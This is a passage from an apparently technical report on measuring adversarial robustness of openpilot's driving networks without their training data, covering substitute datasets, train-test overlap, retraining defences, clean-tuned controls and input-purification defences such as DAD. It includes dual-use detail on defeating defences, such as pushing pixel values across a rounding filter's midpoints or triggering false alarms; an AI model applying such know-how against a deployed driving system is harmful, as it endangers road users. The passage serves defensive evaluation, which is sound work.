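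Four kinds of picture from one dataset are limited evidence, and the result concerns certificates rather than attacks. Photographs may also be easier to recognise than sketches, but that would be a reason not to rely on resemblance, since the difficulty of the new pictures matters too. A small Fréchet distance also does not provide the total variation distance required by the bound in the previous section.

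Several newer benchmarks test models under shifts that no attacker caused, so they bear on robust accuracy only indirectly. *CNS-Bench* (2025) varies the strength of each shift continuously and finds that how models compare depends on the shift's type and strength. *ControlledShifts* (2026) is closer to driving because it tests models that predict the paths of road users. It compares each model's performance on data unlike its training data with that of a naive baseline and that of a copy of the same model whose training data had no such controlled shift. An outsider can use the baseline comparison, for instance by attacking a simple public distance estimator on the same frames, but cannot retrain a copy without the training data.

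### Test pictures that the model has already seen

A substitute dataset can also overstate a model's robustness if it includes some of the withheld training data. Both errors appear in a small experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). The researchers altered the CIFAR-10 pictures to keep only the features that a robust model uses, then trained an ordinary classifier on them. Its robust accuracy was 77% on its own training pictures, 62% on unseen pictures altered in the same way, and 48% on the normal CIFAR-10 test set. If the classifier were used on altered pictures, testing it on its training pictures would overstate its robust accuracy by 15 points, and testing it on normal pictures would understate it by 14.

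The inflation can be much larger with adversarial training. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that withstood attacks on 47% of test images, about 50 percentage points less than on its training images. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so testing without attacks would have revealed little about the size of this gap. The gap was small on MNIST.

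Even a partial overlap matters. Take robust accuracies of 97% on training pictures and 47% on new ones. If a fifth of the test set was in the training data, the evaluator measures

$$0.2\times 97\%+0.8\times 47\%=57\%,$$

which is 10 points too high. The confidence intervals in the previous section give no protection, because they assume that the model's weights do not depend on the test frames.

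Overlap can also reverse a ranking. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, halfway through training, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They call this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. When they continued training a public ImageNet model, its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5%.

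In the experiments with networks of different sizes, the version of each network with the best robust accuracy on test images always did worse on the training images than the final version. An evaluator who tested on training images would therefore have chosen the wrong version. Ordinary test accuracy would not have helped either, since on CIFAR-10 it rose from 86.1% to 86.6% while robust accuracy fell by 8 points.

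A developer can avoid most of this damage by setting some pictures aside and stopping training when robust accuracy on them peaks. Rice and colleagues needed only 1,000 pictures to get within 0.2 points of the best version. But an outsider generally doesn't know whether the developer did this. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) finds that the gap also grows with the size of the changes the attack makes to pictures in training and testing.

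These figures show how bad the inflation can get, but they do not predict it for a large commercial model, because they come from small datasets that the network saw many times. Schmidt and colleagues argue that lack of data is part of the cause. They prove that in a simple artificial problem with two classes, a single example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. Consistent with this, Rice and colleagues saw no severe robust overfitting when they added 500,000 pictures. A model trained on millions of minutes of video may therefore have a much smaller gap. There may also be almost no gap for a model with no defence, if a strong attack breaks it on nearly every picture, whether or not the model was trained on that picture.

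### The case of comma2k19

comma2k19 carries exactly this risk, since it is comma.ai's own footage and older than the current models. Unless comma.ai says which recordings it used for a given release, an evaluator should treat overlap as possible.

The inflation depends on the share of the test set that was in the training data, which could be 100%. The problem remains even though comma2k19 is tiny beside the video used to train openpilot's world model, which suggests that the network is less likely to have memorised it. Even if comma.ai held back these recordings, its customers have very probably driven the same Californian motorways and uploaded the video, so the training data may contain frames very similar to those in the test set.

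Overlap between comma2k19 and openpilot's training data matters more when a defence appears to work than when an attack succeeds. An attack that breaks openpilot on most comma2k19 frames would normally be at least as effective on new frames, but a defence may appear to work only because the model was trained on the test frames. The dataset also lacks city streets, so the figure for everyday driving could be higher or lower. The evaluator can't assume that the errors from overlap and missing city streets cancel out.

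An evaluator can partly check for overlap with the training data by running a membership inference test, which uses a model's outputs to infer which inputs it trained on. Croce and colleagues ran such a test on defended CIFAR-10 models and found that its success depended mostly on the gap between training and test accuracy. In a crude version, the evaluator guesses that a picture was in the training data whenever the model withstands an attack on it. With Schmidt and colleagues' figures, this would be right for 97% of training pictures and 53% of test pictures, or 75% overall if there are equally many of each. If the gap is small, the test detects little, but overlap also inflates the robustness result little. To run the test on openpilot, the evaluator would need frames that are definitely new to the model but otherwise just like those in comma2k19.

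### Fresh recordings

Inputs recorded after the weights were released avoid this overlap, though the model may still have trained on the same road a month earlier. If an evaluator records with an openpilot device and leaves uploading on, the test frames may end up in the training data of the next release. Publishing the footage creates the same risk. A group that wants to compare several releases should keep some of the footage private or record new footage for each release.

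Newly collected test data can still differ in distribution from the original data. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, reports that accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to reproduce ImageNet, was roughly 11 to 14% lower than on the original test set, while the ranking of models stayed stable. The new photographs were somewhat harder to classify. Overlap between training and test data does not explain the drop, because the original test images were not training images either.

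A drop between comma2k19 and new footage would therefore not prove that openpilot had trained on comma2k19, but comparing it with other models' drops can help. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that openpilot's robust accuracy falls from 60% on comma2k19 to 40% on new motorway footage. If three driving models known not to have trained on comma2k19 fall by 5 to 9 points, harder footage probably accounts for less than half of openpilot's 20-point drop, and it becomes a serious possibility that openpilot trained on comma2k19. Li and colleagues found that the drop under the same shift varies widely between models, so one comparison model would not be enough.

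Using several substitute datasets also helps, provided that the evaluator reports each result separately. An average would have hidden most of HAT's collapse under noise, and it would also hide the fact that a defence helps only on comma2k19. If a defence helps on motorways, in cities and at night, there is some reason to expect it to help elsewhere. But public driving datasets may share the same gaps, such as too little snow, and the company may have trained the target model on some of these datasets.

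Adding artificial fog or rain to images is a poor substitute for testing on another dataset. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that, after adjusting for ordinary accuracy, models that handled artificial corruptions well generally did no better on naturally different images. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) similarly finds that large pretrained models do well on datasets with controlled shifts but often less well on real-world ones. Neither study tested attacks on the shifted images, but there is no obvious reason why attacks would make artificial corruptions a better substitute.

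### Testing without labels

New footage often lacks the true distance to the car ahead, because measuring it takes a lidar or a good radar on the recording car. Evaluators commonly use the model's prediction on the clean frame as the reference instead, and count how often the prediction under attack stays within some tolerance of it. This measures consistency rather than correctness, so a broken model that always outputs 40 metres would score 100%.

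Even so, unlabelled frames can prove that a model is not robust. For a true distance $y$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le|f(x+\delta)-y|+|f(x)-y|.$$

If an attack moves the estimate by more than $2\tau$, at least one of the two estimates is off by more than $\tau$, whatever $y$ is. Leaving the frame unchanged is one of the allowed changes, so the frame counts as broken whichever estimate is wrong. With the 5-metre tolerance, if the model outputs 42 metres on the clean frame and 55 under attack, the estimates are 13 metres apart and can't both be within 5 metres of the truth. An attack that reaches only 50 metres doesn't show that the frame is broken, since the car might be 46 metres away, within 5 metres of both estimates. But if a second attack lowers the estimate to 38 metres, the two attacked estimates are 12 metres apart, so the frame is broken.

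The share of frames that this test does not flag is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy for the sample, and computing it requires no labels. The bound is looser than one computed with labels, because the test misses frames on which the model is consistently wrong and frames on which the attack moves a good estimate by 5 to 10 metres.

Consistency is much weaker evidence that a defence works. A heavy blur might make an attack ineffective by hiding the car, so the model returns nearly the same distance for every frame. The evaluator needs at least a small labelled sample to notice this. Suppose the clean estimate is within 3 metres of the truth on 90% of frames, and the attacks move it by no more than 2 metres on 70%. Then both hold on at least 60% of frames, and on those frames the attacked estimate is within 5 metres of the truth. The 60% figure applies only to the attacks tried.

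Labels on the new data may be unnecessary when there are many models to compare. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of defended CIFAR-10 models agreed on attacked pictures. Agreement on the original test set predicted agreement on CIFAR-10.1 with an $R^2$ of 0.99, and agreement under impulse noise with an $R^2$ of 0.95. They conclude that an existing method for estimating ordinary accuracy from such agreement should also work for robust accuracy. However, the method requires a collection of comparable defended models and labelled pictures from the original distribution, and an outsider with a single driving model usually has neither.

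## Retraining a defence on substitute data

Unlike testing on substitute pictures, retraining changes the model's weights, so the evaluator attacks a different model from the one people use. This is unavoidable for adversarial training, because the defence consists of training the network differently.

### The min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each training picture:

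$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\delta_i\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The $x_i$ are the training pictures, the $y_i$ are the correct answers, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong an output is and has a useful gradient.

The developer searches for the maximum with an attack, and for the minimum by ordinary training on the pictures the attack produces. For each batch of pictures, the developer runs several rounds of a gradient attack, moving any colour value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. The developer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and attacks the next batch using the new weights. With ten rounds per batch, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual, because each round needs its own gradient.

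This formula, unlike the definition of robust accuracy, includes the training images. An outsider without them can still run adversarial training in three ways, and each gives evidence about something different.

| Route | Starting point | What the result is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on public data | Shipped weights | A descendant of the target model, for that data and training recipe |
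| Rebuild on public data | Random weights | The training method and the network design |
| Synthesise pictures from the model | Shipped weights | How far the weights alone can support a defence |

None of these routes shows how robust the model would be if its maker ran the same defence on the withheld data.

### Fine-tuning the released weights

Researchers have most often tried retraining on substitute data with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. Its weights are public, but the roughly 400 million picture-caption pairs it learned from are not, so most groups have run adversarial training on ImageNet. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that two versions of CLIP trained this way seemed to do fine on ImageNet but lost about 45 and 50 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs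 that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. The retraining had fitted the models to ImageNet, and they had lost some of what they had learned from the more varied private data.

It helps to know roughly what the withheld data looked like. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) imitated CLIP's training set by drawing a million random picture-caption pairs from LAION-400M, a public web collection. They trained CLIP to match attacked pictures with their own captions, much as OpenAI had trained it on clean ones. Across 14 other datasets, this version did better than versions tuned on ImageNet, which has slightly more pictures, and adding more web pairs improved it steadily. The method also changes the training objective, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. An outsider could similarly imitate openpilot's data with public driving video, but would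 find it much harder to imitate its current objective, which depends on comma.ai's world model.

Fine-tuning can also fail for reasons unrelated to the missing data. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially tuned ordinary released models on five public datasets. They compared two of these models at different attack strengths. Letting the attack move each colour value by 1 step out of 255 reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 14% compared with tuning without attacks. At 4 steps, the smallest drop was 10%, and some models barely learned the new task. Attacks of this strength also delayed learning, with accuracy beginning to rise around the tenth pass through a dataset of everyday objects and only after the thirtieth pass through a dataset of similar-looking aircraft.

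The remedy was to begin training without attacks and then raise the attack strength gradually. When one CLIP-pretrained network was trained on a dataset of car models with the usual method, which uses full-strength attacks from the start, it ended with 2.8% ordinary accuracy and 1.6% robust accuracy. With the gradual schedule, it reached 90.9% and 74.1% from the same starting weights and pictures. An evaluator who had tried only the usual method would have concluded that adversarial training does not work for this network. On a dataset of dog breeds, however, the gradual schedule lowered robust accuracy by a few points for four of the six networks.

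If retraining a defence on substitute data fails, that is weak evidence that the defence cannot work on the target model. Success shows that a model derived from the target is robust on the test data, which may be all the owner of a released model needs if they are willing to deploy the derived model.

### Synthesising pictures from the model

If no suitable public data exists, as with some medical images, an evaluator can try to recover training pictures of a sort from the weights. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *DataFreeShield*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

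$$L_{\text{synth}}=\alpha_1L_{\text{class}}+\alpha_2L_{\text{feature}}+\alpha_3L_{\text{prior}}.$$

The class loss is low when the released model assigns the picture to a class chosen in advance. The feature loss compares the network's activations with the averages and variances that many networks store for each layer during training. These stored numbers are a very compressed summary of the withheld data. The prior loss penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. If the loss weights $\alpha$ are fixed, the pictures are too similar, so Lee and colleagues draw new random weights for every batch.

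They then adversarially train a copy of the model on these pictures. The chosen classes are unreliable as labels, because a synthesised "cat" need not look like a cat, so they train the copy to match the original model's outputs on the clean pictures and to give the same outputs when the pictures are attacked. They also skip updates to any weight if different batches would change it in directions that conflict too much. This is meant to stop the copy from fitting quirks of the synthetic pictures.

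On real CIFAR-10 test images, the largest network reached 43.7% robust accuracy and 86.7% ordinary accuracy, and the smallest reached 22.7% robust accuracy. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps, half of what the RobustBench leaderboard allows, so the defence is far weaker than the best ones trained on real data. The evaluation was careful, as it used AutoAttack, and two further adaptive attacks lowered the 43.7% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

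The medical results show the value of synthesis more clearly, because the obvious substitutes worked poorly there. When Lee and colleagues adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs instead of its own medical images, robust accuracy was zero on three of four medical datasets. Training on synthesised images raised it to between 19% and 32%. On the fourth dataset, of organ scans, the photographs gave 36.5% and the synthesised images 42.6%. Substituting one medical dataset for another also generally worked badly.

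But the networks retrained on synthetic data often lost much of their accuracy on unattacked images. On pathology slides, that accuracy was only 33%. A competing defence that didn't change the network's weights kept 91%, but had almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

It is unclear how well the method would work for driving. It was designed for classifiers and relies on stored layer statistics that not every released network has. For openpilot, an evaluator would have to choose target paths and distances instead of classes, and need sequences of frames that fit together. If the attempt failed, it would be hard to tell whether the defence was unsuitable or the synthetic video was bad.

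### How much the data matters to the method

An evaluator who retrains a model from scratch is no longer testing the shipped weights, and can at most learn how well the training method works. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, showed that the robustness a method achieves can depend on details of the data that hardly affect accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

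They made several versions of CIFAR-10 that differ only in how far the colour values lie from the middle of their range, which they call saturation. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, a value $x$ becomes

$$\hat x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

At level $p=2$ the pictures don't change. Higher levels push pixel values towards 0 or 1, so that at level 16 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91. At $p=\infty$ every value is 0 or 1. People can still recognise the objects in the pictures, although the colours become garish.

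For each version, Ding and colleagues trained one network normally and another adversarially, and tested both on pictures with the same saturation. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Saturation level | Normal training: ordinary accuracy | Adversarial training: ordinary accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (paler) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
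| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinity | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% on the original pictures to 79.7% on the most saturated ones, while the ordinary accuracy of the same adversarially trained networks fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Most of the rise in robust accuracy came by saturation level 16. A normally trained network was only about 2 points less accurate at that level than on the original pictures, so someone who judged the two datasets by normal training would have thought them almost equally difficult.

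Each of these networks was trained and tested on its own version of the data, so the experiment shows that the same adversarial training recipe can give 43% robustness on one dataset and 80% on another with the same objects in it. If an outsider gets 60% with adversarial training on comma2k19, comma.ai might get much more or much less with the same recipe on its own recordings. The experiment does not show that a fixed model becomes more robust on saturated pictures, so an evaluator cannot use it to correct a robustness figure for a shipped model.

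The most saturated case is easy to understand. If every colour value is 0 or 1 and the attacker can move it by only 0.03, a network that learned to round its inputs would undo any attack. That fits the last two figures in the table, which are nearly equal. The intermediate levels are harder to explain. Ding and colleagues tested two natural explanations and found that neither was sufficient. Saturated values lie close to the limits of the scale, which leaves the attacker less room, but letting the attacker go beyond those limits hardly changed the results. Saturation also moves pictures of different classes further apart, but versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes still differed in robustness, for example 91.3% for blurred digits and 98.6% for black-and-white ones.

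Robustness does not necessarily follow ordinary accuracy. An invertible transformation of the images leaves the best possible accuracy unchanged, because a classifier can undo the transformation. Robustness can still change, because the attack's size is fixed in the transformed space.

Ding and colleagues give an example in which $d$ values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an attacker can move each by $\epsilon$. If the class depends on whether the first value exceeds one half, a perfect classifier fails under attack only when that value is within $\epsilon$ of one half, on a share $2\epsilon$ of inputs. If the class depends instead on whether the sum of all values exceeds $d/2$, the attacker can push every value in the same direction, and the share of failures is at least

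$$1-\frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2}.$$

Without an attacker, both classifiers classify every input correctly. Under attack with $\epsilon=8/255$ and 3,072 input values, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the first fails on about 6% of inputs and the second on at least 92%.

The saturated pictures are artificial, but ordinary differences between cameras may have similar effects. When Ding and colleagues made all the pictures brighter or darker, the accuracy of normally trained models barely changed, while the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models varied widely. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 versions also kept improving with more training pictures, which is consistent with the argument by Schmidt and colleagues. comma.ai might therefore have an advantage over an outsider just because it has more video.

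### Tuning without attacks also changes robustness

Suppose an evaluator adversarially fine-tunes a released model and finds it more robust than before. The model has now seen both new images and attacks, so either could have contributed to the change. The new images alone can have a large effect, and its direction is hard to predict.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked this effect during fine-tuning. They took an image network pretrained on 14 million pictures and fine-tuned it without adversarial examples, using seven methods that range from updating every weight to updating only the last layer. This produced 231 models, which they tested repeatedly during training with attacks that changed pixel values by at most 1 step out of 255. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, ordinary accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000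 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. They suggest that the network first adapts its general features to the new task and later learns fragile details that improve accuracy slightly.

On CIFAR-10, tuning only the network's bias terms gave the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On harder datasets, such as Caltech-256 and a dataset of bird species, inserting small trainable modules worked better. Updating every weight performed below average on most of the datasets.

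None of these models had a defence. If the released model does have one, fine-tuning it on clean data can destroy it. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, adapted a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 without further adversarial training. Retraining only the last layer gave a robust accuracy of 42.2%. Tuning the whole network instead raised ordinary accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% but reduced robust accuracy to 3.9%. For a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, however, robust accuracy was higher after tuning the whole network (38.4%) than after retraining only the last layer (15.8%).

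Tuning on clean pictures may also make a model less sensitive to small pixel changes. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that CLIP became somewhat less sensitive after tuning on clean pictures from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Adversarial tuning had a far larger effect, but an evaluator who compared the result only with the original CLIP would attribute all of that effect to the attacks, when some of it may come from tuning on the new pictures alone.

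### Two retrained driving models

Two projects have retrained openpilot's networks on other data. Neither tested a defence, but both show how much retraining can change a driving model even without an attack.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, rebuilt Supercombo from scratch as OP-Deepdive. They knew the network's structure from the public files, but had to work out the training procedure themselves. According to comma.ai, Supercombo was trained on a million minutes of driving. Chen and colleagues had about 2,000 minutes from comma2k19 and several hundred from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving in America and Singapore. Neither dataset had all the labels that Supercombo's outputs require, so OP-Deepdive predicts only the path. To test it on a real device, they had to run the original network alongside it to predict the lanes and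 the car ahead.

For nuScenes, they also fine-tuned the original Supercombo on the same data. The table gives the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path, for points 30 to 50 metres ahead.

| Model | comma2k19 | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Supercombo as shipped | 3.43 m | 11.36 m |
| OP-Deepdive, rebuilt from scratch | 2.34 m | 6.51 m |
| Supercombo, fine-tuned on nuScenes | not reported | 6.25 m |

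On both datasets the rebuilt model had a smaller error than the original at this range, but on comma2k19 its paths were less smooth. Their average jerk, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes, was 4.8 m/s³, against 2.2 for Supercombo and 0.3 for the human drivers. A rebuilt model can match or beat the original on one measure of ordinary driving and still behave differently on others, so there is little reason to assume that the same attacks would fool both. OP-Deepdive also has no output for the car ahead, so it can't be used to test a defence that protects the estimated distance to that car.

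The fine-tuned Supercombo is a more useful baseline than the shipped version for judging an adversarially tuned network. Fine-tuning without any defence cut Supercombo's error on nuScenes from 11.36 to 6.25 metres. Part of the original error probably came from the frame rate, because nuScenes has usable frames only twice a second and Supercombo is designed for a much higher rate. If Chen and colleagues had compared an adversarially tuned network only with the shipped version, they could have mistaken adaptation to nuScenes for robustness.

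The second project started from a much newer openpilot network. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted it to follow a route through junctions, which the shipped model cannot do. They froze the part that processes camera images, trained about 5% of the parameters, and added a small module that feeds in the route and the car's own motion. They trained on public driving logs and simulated drives through scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Another loss term kept every output except the planned path close to the shipped model's, including the estimate for the car ahead.

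The final training moved the trained weights by only 3.9% from their shipped values, measured as the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the original weights. Yet the model's average score on 433 reconstructed scenes in the simulator AlpaSim rose from 0.377 to 0.907 out of 1. The number of scenes with a score of zero, given for at-fault collisions, leaving the road or straying far from the route, fell from 247 to 35. On HUGSIM, a simulator not used in the training, the score rose from 0.182 to 0.460. The original and retrained models both ran with the same added speed-control software. When Gao and colleagues instead passed the planned path straight to the simulator, the AlpaSim score still rose from 0.245 to 0.785.

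The change in weights does not explain all of this, because the new module gave the model information about the route that the shipped model lacked. Gao and colleagues included training examples to keep the network matching the shipped one when the module is switched off, but did not measure whether it still does. A small change in the weights is no evidence that behaviour has stayed the same. A toy model with weights of 100 and 0 on its two inputs ignores the second. If the weights become 100 and 3.9, they have also moved by 3.9%, but the second input now affects every answer.

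Holding the other outputs in place seems to have worked reasonably well for ordinary driving. Removing the speed limit based on the retrained model's estimate for the car ahead raised at-fault front collisions from 15 scenes to 76, so the estimate was still useful. An evaluator could use the same technique to keep a defended model close to the original on clean frames. But two networks can agree on every clean frame and still respond differently to a printed patch, and Gao and colleagues had no reason to check for that.

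### The clean-tuned control

A clean-tuned control separates the effect of the new data from that of the defence. It is a copy of the released model, fine-tuned on the same substitute data for the same number of steps and with the same layers frozen, but without attacks during training. The evaluator then generates new attacks against each of the three models (released, control and defended), because a fixed set of adversarial examples made against the released model would overstate the robustness of both retrained ones.

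Suppose an evaluator does this for the distance to the car ahead, with these invented results:

| Model | Average error under attack (invented) |
|---|---|
| As shipped | 30 m |
| Clean-tuned control | 12 m |
| Adversarially trained | 6 m |

The error fell by 24 metres in total, which splits into

$$\underbrace{30-6}_{24\text{ m in total}}=\underbrace{(30-12)}_{18\text{ m from clean tuning}}+\underbrace{(12-6)}_{6\text{ m from the defence}}.$$

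Only 6 of the 24 metres are due to the defence, so without the control, a report on this experiment would have overstated the defence's effect by a factor of four. An adversarially trained Supercombo needs the same kind of control, because its public training data will differ from comma.ai's in much the same way.

The 18 metres may not be a real improvement for drivers either. If the test frames come from the same dataset as the tuning frames, the control may only have adapted to that dataset's camera and roads. Testing all three models on another dataset that neither retrained copy was tuned on would show how much of each gain remains.

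The defence's apparent benefit also depends on when the control stops training. In the Caltech-256 experiment by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, a clean-tuned model had about 25% robust accuracy at step 400 and 10% at the end. If an adversarially trained model had 40%, the defence would appear to gain 15 points over the step-400 control but 30 over the final one. The natural default is to train both models for the same number of steps. A stricter evaluator would also compare the defence with the most robust version of the control, chosen on separate frames so that the choice does not inflate the control's score. Both kinds of training should be repeated with different random seeds, since a gap of 6 metres could be due to chance if the error varies by 5 metres between runs.

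A control can mislead when the shipped model is already robust. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the error under attack is 8 metres as shipped, 20 metres after clean tuning and 8 metres after adversarial training. The defence reduces the error by 12 metres compared with the control, which fairly measures what the attacks contributed during tuning. But the car's owner would be no better off, because the adversarial training has only repaired the damage done by the substitute data. The evaluator should therefore publish all three errors, the differences between them, and the errors without an attack, in case the defended model has become worse at ordinary driving.

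## Defences added without retraining the model

A defence that processes inputs before they reach the model leaves the model's weights unchanged. The evaluator therefore tests the model that people use, and can use the same model without the defence as an exact control instead of a clean-tuned copy. The withheld training data also matters less, because the model does not have to be retrained. But several of these defences contain their own network, which was trained on other images and may handle the target model's inputs badly.

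| Defence | What happens to the input | What comes out | Other data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A fixed or learned filter alters every picture | The model's answer for the altered picture | None, or clean pictures to train a learned filter |
| Detection and correction | A detector flags suspicious pictures, and a filter alters only those | The model's answer for the original or corrected picture | A dataset to train the detector, and often inputs from the target's own setting |
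| Diffusion purification | The defence adds noise, and a generative model removes it | The model's answer for the regenerated picture | The generative model's training pictures |
| Denoised smoothing | A denoiser cleans many noisy copies, and the model classifies each | The majority answer and a certified radius | The denoiser's training pictures |

Static attacks tend to flatter filters, detectors and purification, whereas denoised smoothing comes with a certificate.

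### Input filters

Let $T$ be the filter and $f$ the unchanged model. For a picture $x$, the defended system outputs $f(T(x))$. The filter is meant to remove the attacker's change and keep what the model needs.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reviews the filters proposed by then. Some cropped and rescaled the picture, smoothed it or reduced the number of colour levels. These need only a few clean pictures, for choosing the filter's strength. Others used a network trained to reconstruct clean pictures, and that training requires a large collection of pictures. Stronger attacks later broke all the filters in the review.

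A filter that rounds colour values can enlarge an attacker's changes. For example, a filter might round each value, from 0 to 255, to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels, which are 36 steps apart. If the attacker can change each value by 8 steps, rounding removes the change to any value close to a level. But if the values are evenly spread, about 44% of them lie within 8 steps of the midpoint between two levels. The attacker can push these across the midpoint, which changes the filter's output by 36 steps. A static attack pushes values across midpoints only by chance.

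### Detection and correction without the training data

Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022) designed *DAD* specifically to defend models whose training data is private. They first train its detector on an unrelated dataset.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on any labelled dataset, such as TinyImageNet, and attack it to get altered copies of the pictures.

2. Train a small three-layer network to tell the clean pictures from the altered ones, using only the classifier's raw class scores.

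3. Attach this small network to the target model, whose weights stay frozen. Adapt it to a mixture of clean and attacked test pictures, without telling it which are which.

4. Send pictures that look clean straight to the target model, and correct the rest first.

The adaptation in step 3 minimises

$$L=L_{\text{ent}}-0.8\,L_{\text{div}}+0.3\,L_{\text{pseudo}}.$$

The first term is low when the detector is confident about each picture. A detector could do this by labelling every picture clean, so the second term rewards it for splitting the pictures evenly between clean and attacked. For the third term, the method groups similar pictures and uses the groups as provisional labels.

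The even split suits a test set in which half the pictures are attacked, but nearly all the pictures a car's camera takes are clean. *DAD++*, the follow-up paper by Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2023), tested different mixes on CUB, a dataset of bird species. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of clean pictures when attacked pictures outnumbered clean ones two to one. It wrongly flagged 23% when the ratio was reversed, and the share of clean pictures in that test was still far smaller than it would be on the road.

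The correction step relies on the observation that attacks mostly alter an image's high frequencies, or finest detail. It takes the Fourier transform, which splits the image into patterns from coarse to fine, and discards everything beyond some radius $r$. A smaller radius removes more of the attack but also more of the object. The method therefore tries every even radius from 2 to 16 and calculates two scores at each. One is the similarity between the filtered and unfiltered images. The other is the share of ten runs in which the target model gives the filtered image the same answer as the unfiltered one, with some of the model's units switched off at random each time. If the answer rarely changes, the filter probably hasn't removed the attack.

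The search continues as long as the similarity exceeds the share of runs in which the model repeats its first answer. Suppose that at radius 8 the similarity is 0.8 and the model repeats its first answer in three of the ten runs. Since 0.8 is more than 0.3, the search continues. If the similarity at radius 10 is 0.85 but the model repeats its answer in nine runs, the search stops because 0.85 is less than 0.9, and the method uses radius 8.

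On a standard 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 91.42% of the pictures altered by AutoAttack and passed 99.96% of the clean ones. At 20 frames a second, that pass rate would still mean a false alarm about every two minutes. With IFGSM, a simpler attack, the detector caught 79.7% of altered pictures and wrongly flagged 9% of clean ones. The whole defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.37%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 93.07% to 93.05%. With a perfect detector, correction would have raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 40.25% using the chosen radii, but only to 24.82% using random ones.

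Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty define adversarial images as those that fool the undefended target model. They computed every attack on that model alone, then passed the resulting images through the detector and the filter. No experiment attacked the whole pipeline, so the 37.37% accuracy was measured under a static attack. It is an upper bound on the defended system's robust accuracy, which could still be close to zero.

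Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty also compare their result with five defences that use training data, which score between 38.5% and 54.4% under AutoAttack. Attacking the network tests the whole defence when the defence consists only of the network's weights. DAD was not attacked as a whole, so the comparison favours it.

The correction step has another weakness, which an adaptive attacker might exploit just by causing false alarms. As Nayak, Khatri and colleagues explain, the step essentially picks the largest radius at which the model's answer differs from its first answer. This helps if the first answer was wrong, but it is likely to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

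DAD++ reduces this damage by filtering less when the detector is unsure. It sets a minimum radius equal to the picture's width multiplied by the probability that the picture is clean. For a picture 32 pixels wide, a probability of 0.9 gives a minimum radius of about 28, which leaves the picture almost unchanged, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 3. On CUB, this raised accuracy on clean pictures from 67.2% to 73.3% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 33.4% to 32.8%. The attacks were again ones that fool the undefended model.

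Accuracy on clean CUB images also depended on the detector's original dataset. It was 73.3% when the detector had learned from the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, but 67.0% when it had learned from greyscale images of clothing. Accuracy under attack was practically the same, so an outsider who picks an unsuitable dataset may notice the lower accuracy only on clean inputs.

DIDIP, one of the methods compared with DAD++, needs no other images because it fits a new network to each input image. It took 38 minutes to process 200 small images, or about 11 seconds each, which is too slow for a moving car.

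### A filter for models behind a service

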